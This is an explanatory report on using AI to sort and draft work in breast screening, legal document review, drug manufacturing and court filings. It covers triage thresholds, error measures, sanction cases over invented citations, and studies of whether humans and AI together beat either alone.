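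PRAIM is most useful for its data on the examinations that a stricter sorting system would leave unread. The software labelled 262,055 examinations normal, but radiologists read them anyway and found 45 cancers, or about one in 5,800. The true number is probably higher, because some cancers will have escaped both the software and the radiologists. Eisemann and colleagues had not yet counted interval cancers.

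In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the normal-labelled examinations, while the safety net led to 204 diagnoses that they would otherwise have missed, according to the paper. The paper calculates that if nobody had read the normal-labelled examinations, readings would have fallen by 56.7%, yet because of the safety net's additional diagnoses, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. These numbers make leaving those examinations unread look like a good trade, but the missed cancers would be in different women from those the safety net helps.

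### What moving the threshold does

Sorting software usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold below which an item gets less attention or none. Raising the threshold saves more work but misses more of the items that matter. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, measured this trade-off on 114,229 old mammograms from one American centre, 864 of which came from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They used scores from Mirai, a freely available program that estimates cancer risk, and worked out what would have happened if radiologists had not read the mammograms that scored below each threshold.

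| Threshold | Examinations left unread | Cancers among them | Cancers radiologists had caught | False alarms avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 2,444 |
| 0.10 | 63,927 (56%) | 123 | 75 | 4,109 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 5,803 |

The fourth column is the fairest measure of the harm because it counts only cancers that radiologists had detected. At the lowest threshold, the hospital misses one of these cancers for every 1,370 examinations it leaves unread. If it raises the threshold from 0.05 to 0.10, it misses one more for every 507 additional unread examinations, and if it goes from 0.10 to 0.20, it misses one more for every 323. The average at the highest threshold is one in 604, so a manager who looked only at the average would underestimate the harm from the last increase.

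The net harm may be smaller than these losses if radiologists do better with fewer examinations to read. At the lowest threshold, 129 of the remaining examinations showed cancers that radiologists had originally missed. If they caught 30% of these, they would find about 39 more cancers, which exceeds the 30 lost. But Bernstein and colleagues used 30% only as an illustration and say that the true rate is unknown.

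The quality of the software matters as much as the threshold. At the highest threshold in the table, radiologists would miss about 20% of the cancers they had caught. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian simulation in which different software cut reading by about 70% and missed only 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the patients and types of image differed and Norwegian practice uses two readers. Still, the gap is large enough that one program's trade-off is a poor guide to another's.

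A threshold can also go out of date. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues set one for Google's mammography software using British images from 2016 (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, 2026). In 2023 they ran the software at two London screening services without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers noticed within about two weeks and raised the threshold. They might have taken much longer to notice a shift in the other direction, because software that flags too few women only shortens the worklist.

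### Document review in lawsuits

In American civil cases, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other side requests. Lawyers were using classifiers to find these long before ChatGPT, under the name technology-assisted review. A typical review goes as follows:

1. The legal team collects the documents and removes duplicates and system files.
2. A lawyer who knows the case labels some of them as relevant or irrelevant.
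3. The software learns from these labels and scores the remaining documents.
4. Lawyers read the documents with the highest scores. Their decisions go back into the training, so the ranking improves as they work.
5. When new batches contain hardly any relevant documents, the team stops and sets the rest aside unread.
6. Lawyers read a random sample of these discards to estimate how many relevant documents they have missed.
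7. They check the relevant documents for confidential advice, which they can usually withhold, and hand over the others.

Sorting needs a deliberate check of the discarded documents. The sixth step is that check, and it gives two measures. **Elusion** is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. **Recall**, also called sensitivity, is the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

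Suppose a team starts with 100,000 documents and discards 80,000. A sample of 2,000 discards contains 10 relevant documents, so elusion is 0.5%, and the team has probably missed about 400 (0.5% of 80,000). If it found 4,600 relevant documents among the 20,000 it kept, there were about 5,000 in total and recall is 92%.

This estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 10 documents. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed is about 190 to 740, which puts recall between 86% and 96%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but lawyers would have to read more irrelevant documents.

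A review can also have low elusion and still miss most of the relevant documents. If the team had found only 100 relevant documents instead of 4,600, the same sample would still give 0.5% elusion, but recall would be 20%. A lawyer who tells a court that 99.5% of the discards were irrelevant has therefore said very little about whether the review worked. Bernstein and colleagues' figures have the same weakness. At the highest threshold, only 0.26% of the unread mammograms came from women with cancer, but those women accounted for a quarter of all the cancers.

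Recall also counts every relevant document equally, though one email that proves fraud may matter more than the other 399 missing documents together. Reading the 10 relevant documents in the sample can help the team decide whether to stop. If all 10 repeat known facts, the review is probably good enough, but if one is new and important, the team should keep looking.

Lawyers who read every document don't come close to finding 100% of the relevant ones, though a client who assumes they do may think a recall of 92% is low. Lawyers can also badly misjudge their own searches. In *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (1985), David Blair and M. E. Maron showed that lawyers who searched about 40,000 documents by keyword believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, when they had found about 20%.

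Reading every document is better than that but still unreliable. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Herbert Roitblat, Anne Kershaw and Patrick Oot had two new teams of people review a sample of documents from a finished case. Each team picked out only about half of the documents that the original reviewers had marked relevant, and two software systems did about as well. The original reviewers could also be wrong, so these results measure agreement more than accuracy.

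In *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011), Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared assisted and manual review more directly, using five tasks from a public research exercise. The assisted reviews found an average of 77% of the relevant documents, compared with 59% for people who read everything. Of the documents selected, 85% were relevant in the assisted reviews and 32% in the manual ones. Assisted review also required people to read only about 2% of the collection. But Grossman and Cormack chose two of the strongest entries in the exercise, one of them from Cormack's own university, so the results show what assisted review can achieve rather than what an average firm should expect.

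LLMs change the second and third steps. The lawyer describes what counts as relevant instead of labelling examples, and the model applies the description to each document. This saves time at the start, but a gap in the description can exclude a whole category of documents. If employees referred to a secret deal by a code name the lawyer didn't know, the model may discard every email that uses it. The elusion test works just as well here, because it doesn't depend on how the software sorts documents. A firm can use it to compare an LLM with an older classifier on its own documents, without relying on either vendor's figures.

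### Inspecting injectable drugs

Manufacturers of injectable drugs have to inspect every container for particles, cracks and other visible defects. Human inspectors hold each vial for a few seconds against a black background and then a white one. Automated machines spin the vial, stop it suddenly and take several pictures while the liquid is still moving. A speck that moves between pictures is in the liquid, while one that stays still is probably a mark on the glass. Newer machines use trained classifiers to tell air bubbles from glass fragments, which older machines often confused.

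No inspector detects every defect, so the usual standard for a machine is that it should do at least as well as people. The engineer Julius Knapp developed a way to test this around 1980. In a common version of the **Knapp test**:

1. The manufacturer puts together a set of vials, some good and some defective.
2. Five inspectors each examine the whole set ten times, without knowing which vials are defective. Every vial therefore has 50 inspections.
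3. The manufacturer calculates how often the inspectors rejected each vial. Those that they rejected at least 70% of the time form the "reject zone".
4. The machine inspects the same set repeatedly.
5. The machine passes if its average rejection rate in the reject zone is at least as high as the inspectors' rate.

The manufacturer also checks how many good vials the machine rejects, since a machine that rejected everything would pass the fifth step.

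The test compares average rejection rates, so a machine can pass it while consistently missing one type of defect. Suppose 20 vials are in the reject zone, and inspectors reject them 85% of the time on average. A machine that always rejects 18 of them and never rejects the other two has a rate of 90%, so it passes the test. But if those two vials contain clear glass fragments at the bottom, the machine may accept every such vial, while people would have caught most of them. A manufacturer should therefore check the results for each type of defect, and require a higher rejection rate for glass in the liquid than for a scratch on the outside.

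The other weakness of the Knapp test is that human performance defines the reject zone. A defect that inspectors notice only a third of the time doesn't count towards the result, even if it is dangerous. The test can therefore show that a machine is a fair replacement for people, but not that either detects defects well enough.

After the machine sorts a batch, people usually inspect a random sample of the vials it accepted. This check works like an elusion test and, like the fill-volume samples in the FDA's example, would usually miss a single bad vial.

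### Sorting side-effect reports

Drug companies must also collect reports of side effects after a drug goes on sale. These arrive in emails, phone notes, journal articles and social media posts, along with many messages about other things, such as a late delivery. Staff have to find the real reports, remove duplicates and decide which are serious, for instance because the patient died or went to hospital. Serious reports have short legal deadlines, often 15 days.

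AI can do each of these steps, but their errors have different consequences. If the software ranks a serious report as minor, someone will still read it, though perhaps after the deadline. If it classifies the report as a delivery complaint, the safety staff may never see it. A company can reduce this risk by letting the software rank every message but discard only those that are plainly irrelevant.

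Losing even a few reports can matter, because they may be the first sign of a rare and dangerous side effect. Sampling the discarded messages gives little protection against such losses. If staff read 3,000 discarded messages and find no reports, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains one, but among 60,000 messages that still allows for up to 60 lost reports. The losses are also unlikely to be random. Software trained on doctors' letters may recognise "myocardial infarction" but miss a report from a patient who writes that it felt like an elephant was sitting on their chest. Staff should therefore take extra samples from the kinds of message the software is most likely to misread.

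### Does sorting leave people with harder work?

One objection to AI sorting is that it takes away the easy items and leaves staff with harder, more tiring work. According to a commentary in Diagnostic Imaging (2026), radiologists will spend less time on normal examinations and more on complex or ambiguous ones. Similarly, lawyers may be left with documents of arguable relevance, and inspectors with vials that a machine couldn't classify.

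In screening, though, cancer is less concentrated in the remaining cases than the objection suggests. When Bernstein and colleagues removed 75% of the mammograms, 97.8% of those left still came from women without cancer. Many of these would look more suspicious than the ones removed, but the radiologist would still have to stay alert for a rare problem, which people find difficult.

MASAI and PRAIM can't show how tiring the remaining examinations are, because radiologists in both studies still read the easy ones. A Spanish trial with 31,301 women comes closer, because its software labelled 19,917 examinations normal without any human reading, according to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening*. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that this strategy found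 15% more cancers but also called back nearly 15% more women. These results show no sign of a collapse in detection, but neither figure measures fatigue.

The objection is strongest on time. In PRAIM's AI group, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination labelled normal and 67 seconds on any other. Examinations labelled normal made up 59.4% of the total, so the overall average was about 50 seconds. Removing them would cut the number of examinations by 59% but reading time by only 46%. For every 1,000 women screened, one radiologist's reading would fall from about 14 hours to 7.6. This is a large saving, but the remaining examinations would take an average of 67 seconds, a third longer than before. If a hospital keeps its old target for examinations per hour, its radiologists will have about a quarter less time for each one than they need.

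## Letting AI write the first draft: what people must check

When AI writes a draft, most of its errors are on the page that a radiologist or lawyer reads before signing, whereas the most dangerous errors in AI sorting are in the items nobody opens. But a false sentence in a draft usually looks just like the true ones around it, so the reviewer can identify it only by checking the draft against something else, such as the scan or the court decision.

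Some errors are omissions. A draft radiology report may leave out a lung nodule, and a draft brief may leave out the client's best argument. So a reviewer has to check both that the sources support each statement in the draft and that the draft includes everything important in the sources. Someone who only checks the draft line by line will miss omissions.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) groups the mistakes in AI-written legal work by what catches them. The categories also fit medical reports and drug records, with small changes.

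| Error | In a legal brief | In a medical report or drug record | What finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A court decision that doesn't exist | An earlier scan that the patient never had | Automatic lookup |
| Misstated source | A real decision that doesn't support the point | A measurement from the wrong lung | Reading the source |
| Outdated source | A decision that a higher court has overturned | A test method that the company has replaced | A register of what is still valid |
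| Omission | A strong argument left out | A missing nodule or a missing test | Someone who knows the case, the patient or the rules |

Invented sources are the only errors that are easy to find. For court decisions, for example, people can use the free lookup tool from the Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works.

### When checking costs less than writing

An AI draft saves time if:

**prompting + checking + correcting < writing from scratch**

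Suppose a lawyer needs ten hours to write a brief with 40 citations. With AI, the lawyer spends half an hour explaining the case to the program, ten minutes reading each cited decision and an hour on corrections. That comes to 8 hours and 10 minutes, a saving of less than two hours. If one draft in five relies on a decision that doesn't support it, and the lawyer has to spend another ten hours rewriting the brief, the average rises by two hours and the saving disappears.

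The same lawyer could instead check only that the 40 decisions exist, which takes perhaps ten minutes, and finish in 1 hour and 40 minutes. Most of the time that AI seems to save in this example comes from not reading the decisions.

Checking an AI draft can take as much work as writing one, because writing includes much of the checking. A lawyer who writes a brief reads each court decision before citing it, and so knows whether it fits. With an AI draft, the lawyer has to read each decision afterwards and also work out why the program cited it.

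Checking a draft takes much less work when the reviewer already knows what it should contain. A radiologist who dictated the findings a minute ago can quickly see whether an AI-written conclusion matches them. Checking is also easy when all the facts are in one place, as when an analyst compares a summary of 12 test results with the table they came from.

If the author doesn't check an AI draft, other people have to. According to TRT Haber's *İngiltere'de yargıya yapay zeka uyarısı*, the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, has complained of rambling AI-written filings that run to sixty pages where a person would have written three. According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), the chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court has noticed that people without lawyers now file documents that are better written but contain more fictitious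 references, which the courts have to verify one by one.

### Randomized trials on legal tasks

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz ran the first randomized trial of AI help with legal analysis (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). They had 60 law students complete four tasks each, some with GPT-4 and some without. They timed the students and graded the work without knowing who had used AI. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and the weakest students gained the most. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

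Schwarcz and other colleagues then tested two newer kinds of tool in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). One was o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The other was Vincent, a legal product that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), meaning that it searches legal sources and then writes its answer from what it finds. According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students from two universities each did two tasks with o1-preview, two with Vincent and two without AI. The tasks included writing to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint.

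Both tools clearly improved the quality of the work, which GPT-4 had not done. They also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent and 34% to 140% with o1-preview. But students who used o1-preview submitted more invented material. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which sells Vincent, claims that students invented less with Vincent than without any AI. In their own summary, the researchers describe the amounts with and without Vincent as roughly equal. Even so, adding speed without adding inventions is a good result for a RAG tool, and the comparison shows that people working without AI also get things wrong.

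These trials probably overstate how much time an experienced lawyer would save. Students write slowly, so they have more time to save, and the trials timed them only until they handed in their work, before any supervisor had checked it. One of the researchers acknowledges in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that reviewing and correcting AI-assisted work has often been slower than writing it directly, or has produced worse results, especially for highly skilled lawyers and where precision matters most. The article also argues that the evidence is now shifting in AI's favour.

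### Error rates of legal research tools

Sellers of legal research tools have presented RAG as a cure for hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested that claim on leading commercial products. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law or a fact wrong, or if it was "misgrounded", meaning that it described the law correctly but cited a source that doesn't support the statement (infoDOCKET, 2024).

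Stanford HAI reported in 2024 that, by that definition, two of the tools gave incorrect information more than 17% of the time and a third, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, did so more than 34% of the time. All of them did better than GPT-4 without legal sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the range in the published version of the study as 17% to 33%.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the researchers appear to have tested older versions, so these figures are not a sound basis for choosing a product today. The distinction between wrong and misgrounded answers is still useful, because a lawyer who only confirms that a cited decision exists will catch neither kind of error.

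A newer test suggests that the remaining errors are harder to find. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, on briefs written by the strongest current models. The models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. Every citation in such a brief may be real. As tools invent fewer cases, lawyers will probably find fewer errors per hour of checking, and finding each one will take more knowledge of the case.

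### The odds for a whole brief

A small error rate per citation adds up over a whole document. Suppose a brief has 40 citations and each independently has a 2% chance of being false. The chance that all 40 are true is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the brief has about a 55% chance of containing at least one false citation.

| Chance that each citation is false | Chance of at least one in 40 |
|---|---|
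| 5% | 87% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 0.5% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

A reviewer who catches nine out of ten false citations lowers their rate from 2% to 0.2%. About one brief in 13 would still contain a false citation.

Checking a sample of the citations isn't enough. If one of a brief's 40 citations is false, a lawyer who checks ten has a 25% chance of finding it. Sampling works for discarded emails because the team wants to estimate how many relevant ones it missed, but a single invented case in a brief can be enough for a sanction.

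False citations tend to cluster in the same briefs, because a lawyer who trusts AI for one citation has usually trusted it for others. Fewer briefs than the table suggests will therefore contain a false citation, but those that do will contain several. A reviewer who finds one false citation has good reason to recheck all the others.

### Invented citations in court

In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers filed a brief in 2023 that cited at least six decisions invented by ChatGPT. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two at first stood by them and submitted supposed copies, also written by ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they had defended the citations instead of correcting the record.

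A much harsher sanction followed in February 2026. A lawyer defending a company in a trademark dispute had filed a brief in which 14 of the 60 cited cases didn't exist. He said he had put it through three rounds of AI review, but he never checked the citations himself, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). Another defendant's lawyer spotted the errors within two days. Judge Failla writes in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd. v. Affable Avenue LLC* that the lawyer who filed the brief then gave the court a written explanation that attributed to *Mata* a quotation that doesn't appear there, and that his next brief cited another nonexistent case.

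The two reference numbers in that last citation led to real pages, one in a criminal appeal and the other in a dispute about pet shops. Software that checked only whether the numbers were valid would have accepted the citation, so the lookup must also compare the case names. The lawyer had cited the correct case in an earlier filing, and he blamed the mistake on a final check of his citations.

Judge Failla entered default judgment against the client because of its lawyer's conduct. In October she also ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had uncovered the false citations, which gives a rough idea of the cost when a lawyer leaves the checking of a brief to others.

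Three other cases involve checks that people skipped or did badly:

- In Louisiana, a law clerk found invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to fix them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations and fined him $1,000, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports.
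- In Illinois, a partner who had used ChatGPT said she knew that other partners would review her work. The lead lawyer said he did not regard checking the cases as part of his final review. He also argued that only one of the 58 cited cases was false, but the other side found 14 places where a cited case didn't support the claim. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the sanctions came to $60,000.
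- In Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that the cases were supposed to prove. The court called this a cover-up. The penalty of $110,204.38 is the largest in an American case involving a lawyer, according to a count by Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company.

The Oregon case matters to anyone who corrects a draft because a reviewer who finds a false source also has to reconsider the sentence that relied on it.

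AI tools made for lawyers have also led to errors in court filings. In *United States v. Farris*, a court-appointed lawyer had a staff member draft appeal briefs with Westlaw's CoCounsel and did not check them well enough, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. The briefs contained inaccurate quotations and misstated what courts had decided. In April 2026 the appeals court removed the lawyer and denied him payment, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). The AI Incident Database reports that his client had to wait while a new lawyer started the briefing again.

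Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps the most widely cited count of such cases. According to Vaquill AI, his database grew from 1,455 decisions in mid-May 2026 to 2,184 by 12 October, 1,492 of them from the United States. Most of the American cases involve people without a lawyer, but the number involving lawyers has also grown quickly, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Droit-inc reports 284 Canadian decisions by early November, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) lists 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom.

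The counts in the database show that false citations regularly get past the lawyers who sign the briefs, more because of inattention and misplaced trust than because citations are hard to check. They don't show how often AI drafts contain false citations, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers have filed. Use has grown rapidly, so the number of cases could rise even while the tools improve. The counts also leave out fakes that opponents and judges miss.

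### Radiology reports drafted by AI

A radiologist who checks an AI draft against the scan still has to read the scan, so the draft mostly saves the time spent dictating the report.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted X-ray reports in ordinary practice at an American health system that had built its own drafting software. They compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported using AI drafts to the same number reported without them. Reports took an average of 160 seconds with the drafts and 189 seconds without, a reduction of 15.5%. Other radiologists reviewed a sample of 800 reports and found no significant difference in accuracy or writing quality.

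Saving about half a minute per X-ray adds up to about 49 minutes per 100 X-rays, which is useful to a busy department. But the study was not randomized, so other differences between the two sets of X-rays may explain part of the saving.

The study also shows why radiologists must look for problems the draft doesn't mention. The software flagged 72.7% of the X-rays that showed an unexpected collapsed lung, with very few false alarms. A radiologist who relied on it would have had no warning of the other 27.3%.

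In an older pilot study, *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta and colleagues (2024) gave three radiologists simulated AI drafts, half of which contained one to three deliberate errors. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, and the final reports did not contain significantly more serious errors. With only three readers, though, the study could easily have missed a real increase.

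American law treats software that analyses a medical image as a medical device, so a company needs the FDA's authorization to sell a program that drafts reports from scans. A program that only turns a radiologist's dictated findings into a conclusion may fall outside that rule. The FDA has not yet decided how much evidence it will require for generative devices.

The two kinds of draft also need different checks. When AI writes a conclusion from dictated findings, the radiologist compares two short texts, and the main risks are an omitted finding or a missing "no". When AI writes a report from the scan, the radiologist has to check it against the image, which is the only source.

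### Drug-quality documents

In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter about unreviewed AI-written documents to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company that made homeopathic products. In *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the agency requires someone authorised by the company's quality unit to review and clear whatever the AI produces, but does not object to AI drafting itself.

The most instructive error was the omission of process validation, which means demonstrating that a manufacturing process reliably produces what the specification requires. The company had sold its products without it, and the owner told inspectors that they hadn't known about the requirement because the AI agent they used had never mentioned it. Only a reviewer who already knew the rules would have noticed the omission. Others could have compared every AI-written procedure with its sources and still missed it, because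 none of the procedures covered process validation.

Inspectors also found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The letter is therefore weak evidence of how AI drafting affects a well-run factory. The letter was the fourth from the FDA to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

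Based on the letter, BioPharm International (2026) recommends that a company give the AI only approved source documents, have a qualified person review the draft, get the quality unit's approval, keep earlier versions and retain evidence that somebody checked the final version. How much work this takes depends on the document.

For a **test record**, the company should avoid using an LLM to write the numbers. Ordinary software can copy results from the instrument exactly, whereas a person would have to check each number in an AI draft against the original. An LLM can still write the sentences around the results.

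A **deviation report** explains how and why someone departed from a procedure. Suppose an AI draft reads: "The freezer warmed to −10 °C for two hours because an operator left the door open." The temperature log confirms the warming, but the open door may be a guess, since these reports usually name a cause and the model has learned to supply one. The reviewer should check what evidence supports the cause and delete the cause if there is none. A wrong cause does more harm than a clumsy sentence. If the freezer is actually faulty, the company will retrain its operators and leave the freezer in place.

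A **safety narrative** is an account of one patient's side effect. The order of events matters most. If a rash appeared two days after the first tablet, the drug may have caused it, but if the draft reverses the dates, the drug appears not to have caused it. Software can compare the dates, doses and ages in the draft with the company's database. A person still has to read the original report for anything the draft left out, such as a second drug the patient started in the same week.

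### Making a draft easier to check

**Links to sources** save reviewers time searching. If a link takes the lawyer in the earlier example straight to the relevant passage, and this cuts the time to check a citation from ten minutes to four, checking all 40 takes 2 hours and 40 minutes instead of 6 hours and 40 minutes, which makes AI drafting clearly worthwhile. But a passage read on its own can mislead, for instance because judges often set out the losing side's argument before rejecting it. A link can also make a misgrounded claim look better supported than it is. Links don't help reviewers find omissions, because a missing point has no sentence to attach a link to.

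**Separate verification** means splitting the draft into individual claims and checking each against the evidence. Software is good at checking whether cited court decisions exist. Free Law Project's tool for developers can compare every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million citations.

Asking another AI to review the text is less reliable, as the three rounds of AI review in *Flycatcher* show. Suppose a draft contains ten errors and an AI checker catches eight. A second checker that also catches 80%, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, will leave 0.4 errors on average. If it misses the same errors as the first, two will remain. A checker that has to find the supporting passage in the original document is therefore more useful than one that only judges whether the draft sounds right.

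**Marked uncertainty**, in which the AI highlights the claims it rates least certain, would save the most time if it worked. Suppose a draft makes 100 claims, five of them false, and the AI marks 20 as uncertain. If the marks cover four of the false claims, a reviewer can find most of the errors by checking only those 20. If the marks are no better than chance, they cover only one, and the reviewer may pay less attention to the 80 unmarked claims that contain the other four. An organisation can test this by fully checking a few dozen drafts and counting how many of the errors were marked. Invented citations are a hard test for this method because legal citations always follow the same format, so an AI can easily produce a fake one that looks right, as Charlotin told the news agency AFP in a report carried by The Straits Times.

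To catch omissions, the reviewer can make a short list of what the draft should cover before opening it. A radiologist can look at the scan first, as the Swedish screening trial asked its readers to do before they displayed the AI's marks. A lawyer can write down the three or four arguments the client's case depends on, and a drug maker can keep a list of the tests and studies the rules require. Each then checks the draft against the list. This takes a few minutes, but it only works if the reviewer knows enough to write the list without the AI's help.

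## Does a human with AI do better than either alone?

Checking an AI's work takes time and money, so an organisation needs to know whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. **Complementarity** means that the pair does better than either the person or the AI alone. Most studies make an easier comparison, between a professional with AI and the same professional without it. If a lawyer makes ten errors alone and six with AI, the AI has helped the lawyer. But if the AI alone makes only four, the pair does worse than the AI would without the lawyer.

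### How a pair can beat both members

Suppose a radiologist misses 20% of cancers, an AI program misses 10%, and their misses are unrelated. Both then miss the same cancer only 2% of the time (0.20 × 0.10), so if either one can raise an alarm, the pair finds 98% of cancers. The price is more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1.5% of healthy women, the pair flags about 3% (1 − 0.985²). In the earlier example of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, the possible rules compare as follows:

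| Who has to flag the image | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 48 | 149 |
| AI alone | 54 | 149 |
| Either one | 59 | 296 |
| Both | 43 | 2 |

Flagging a case when either the human or the AI suspects cancer finds about five more cancers than AI alone, with roughly 30 more false alarms for each extra cancer. This doesn't prove that the two complement each other, because the AI alone could also find more cancers if the hospital lowered its threshold. A fair test would lower the threshold until the AI alone raised 296 false alarms, as many as the combination did, and then count the cancers it found.

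The 2% figure also depends on the radiologist's misses being unrelated to the AI's. That is unlikely, because a faint tumour in dense tissue is hard for either to see. If the radiologist misses half of the cancers that the AI misses, the pair misses 5%. If the radiologist misses all of them, the pair misses 10% and finds no more than the AI does alone.

In most hospitals, the radiologist sees the AI's alarm and decides whether to accept it, so neither rule applies. Out of 100 cancers, this radiologist finds 80 unaided, and the AI flags 18 of the other 20. If the radiologist accepts half of those 18 alarms, the pair finds 89 cancers, one fewer than the AI alone. The pair's results therefore depend on how well the radiologist tells the AI's correct alarms from its false ones.

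### Results from 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

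The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone got 81% of the birds right, and with AI they got 90%. They got 55% of the hotel reviews right alone and 69% with AI, so they would have done better to accept all the AI's answers. Across all the experiments, pairs beat people alone by 0.46 on average when people were better than the AI, and fell 0.54 short of the AI alone when the AI was better.

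Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, a human with AI will do better than either alone less often as AI improves, at least where a person has the final say, as in more than 95% of the systems they covered.

The type of task mattered too. Pairs did worse than their better member, by 0.27, when people chose among fixed options, such as whether a review was fake. They did better, by 0.19, when people created something, such as a text or a picture. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 results and could be chance, though the difference between the two types of task probably isn't. The creative-task result is mildly encouraging for AI drafting. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

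These averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and the participants included doctors, students and people doing small online tasks for pay. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they are weak evidence about current AI. Choosing the better of the human and the AI after seeing their scores also makes that one look slightly better than it is, because a high score is often partly luck.

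### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) tested professional radiologists with and without AI. The AI program, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gives the probability that a patient has each of 14 conditions. In the first of three designs, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients. They had only the X-ray for 15 patients, the X-ray and the AI's probabilities for another 15, the X-ray and the patient's clinical history for another 15, and all three for the remaining 15. In the other two designs, 68 radiologists read the same patients' X-rays both with and without AI.

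The radiologists estimated the probability of each condition and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and an ideal combination of AI and radiologist would have reached 0.88. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although it moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

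The lack of an average effect hides both gains and losses. Radiologists did better with AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its probability was near the middle. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, which the paper calls automation neglect. They also treated the AI's output as fresh evidence, although both had looked at the same image. The estimated weights give a simple formula:

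**new odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (strength of AI evidence)^0.26**

Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI gives a result that is eight times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. If this evidence is entirely new, the odds should rise to 8 to 4, a probability of 67%. If the result reflects only a shadow that the radiologist had already considered, the probability should stay at 20%. The formula puts the radiologist's estimate at about 34% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

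Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give most cases to either a radiologist or AI alone, and few to a radiologist using AI. They also calculate that many more cases would go to the assisted radiologist if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, so training might change this conclusion. A short introduction, in which participants studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, was not enough. In a survey afterwards, only 16% of participants described the AI as inaccurate.

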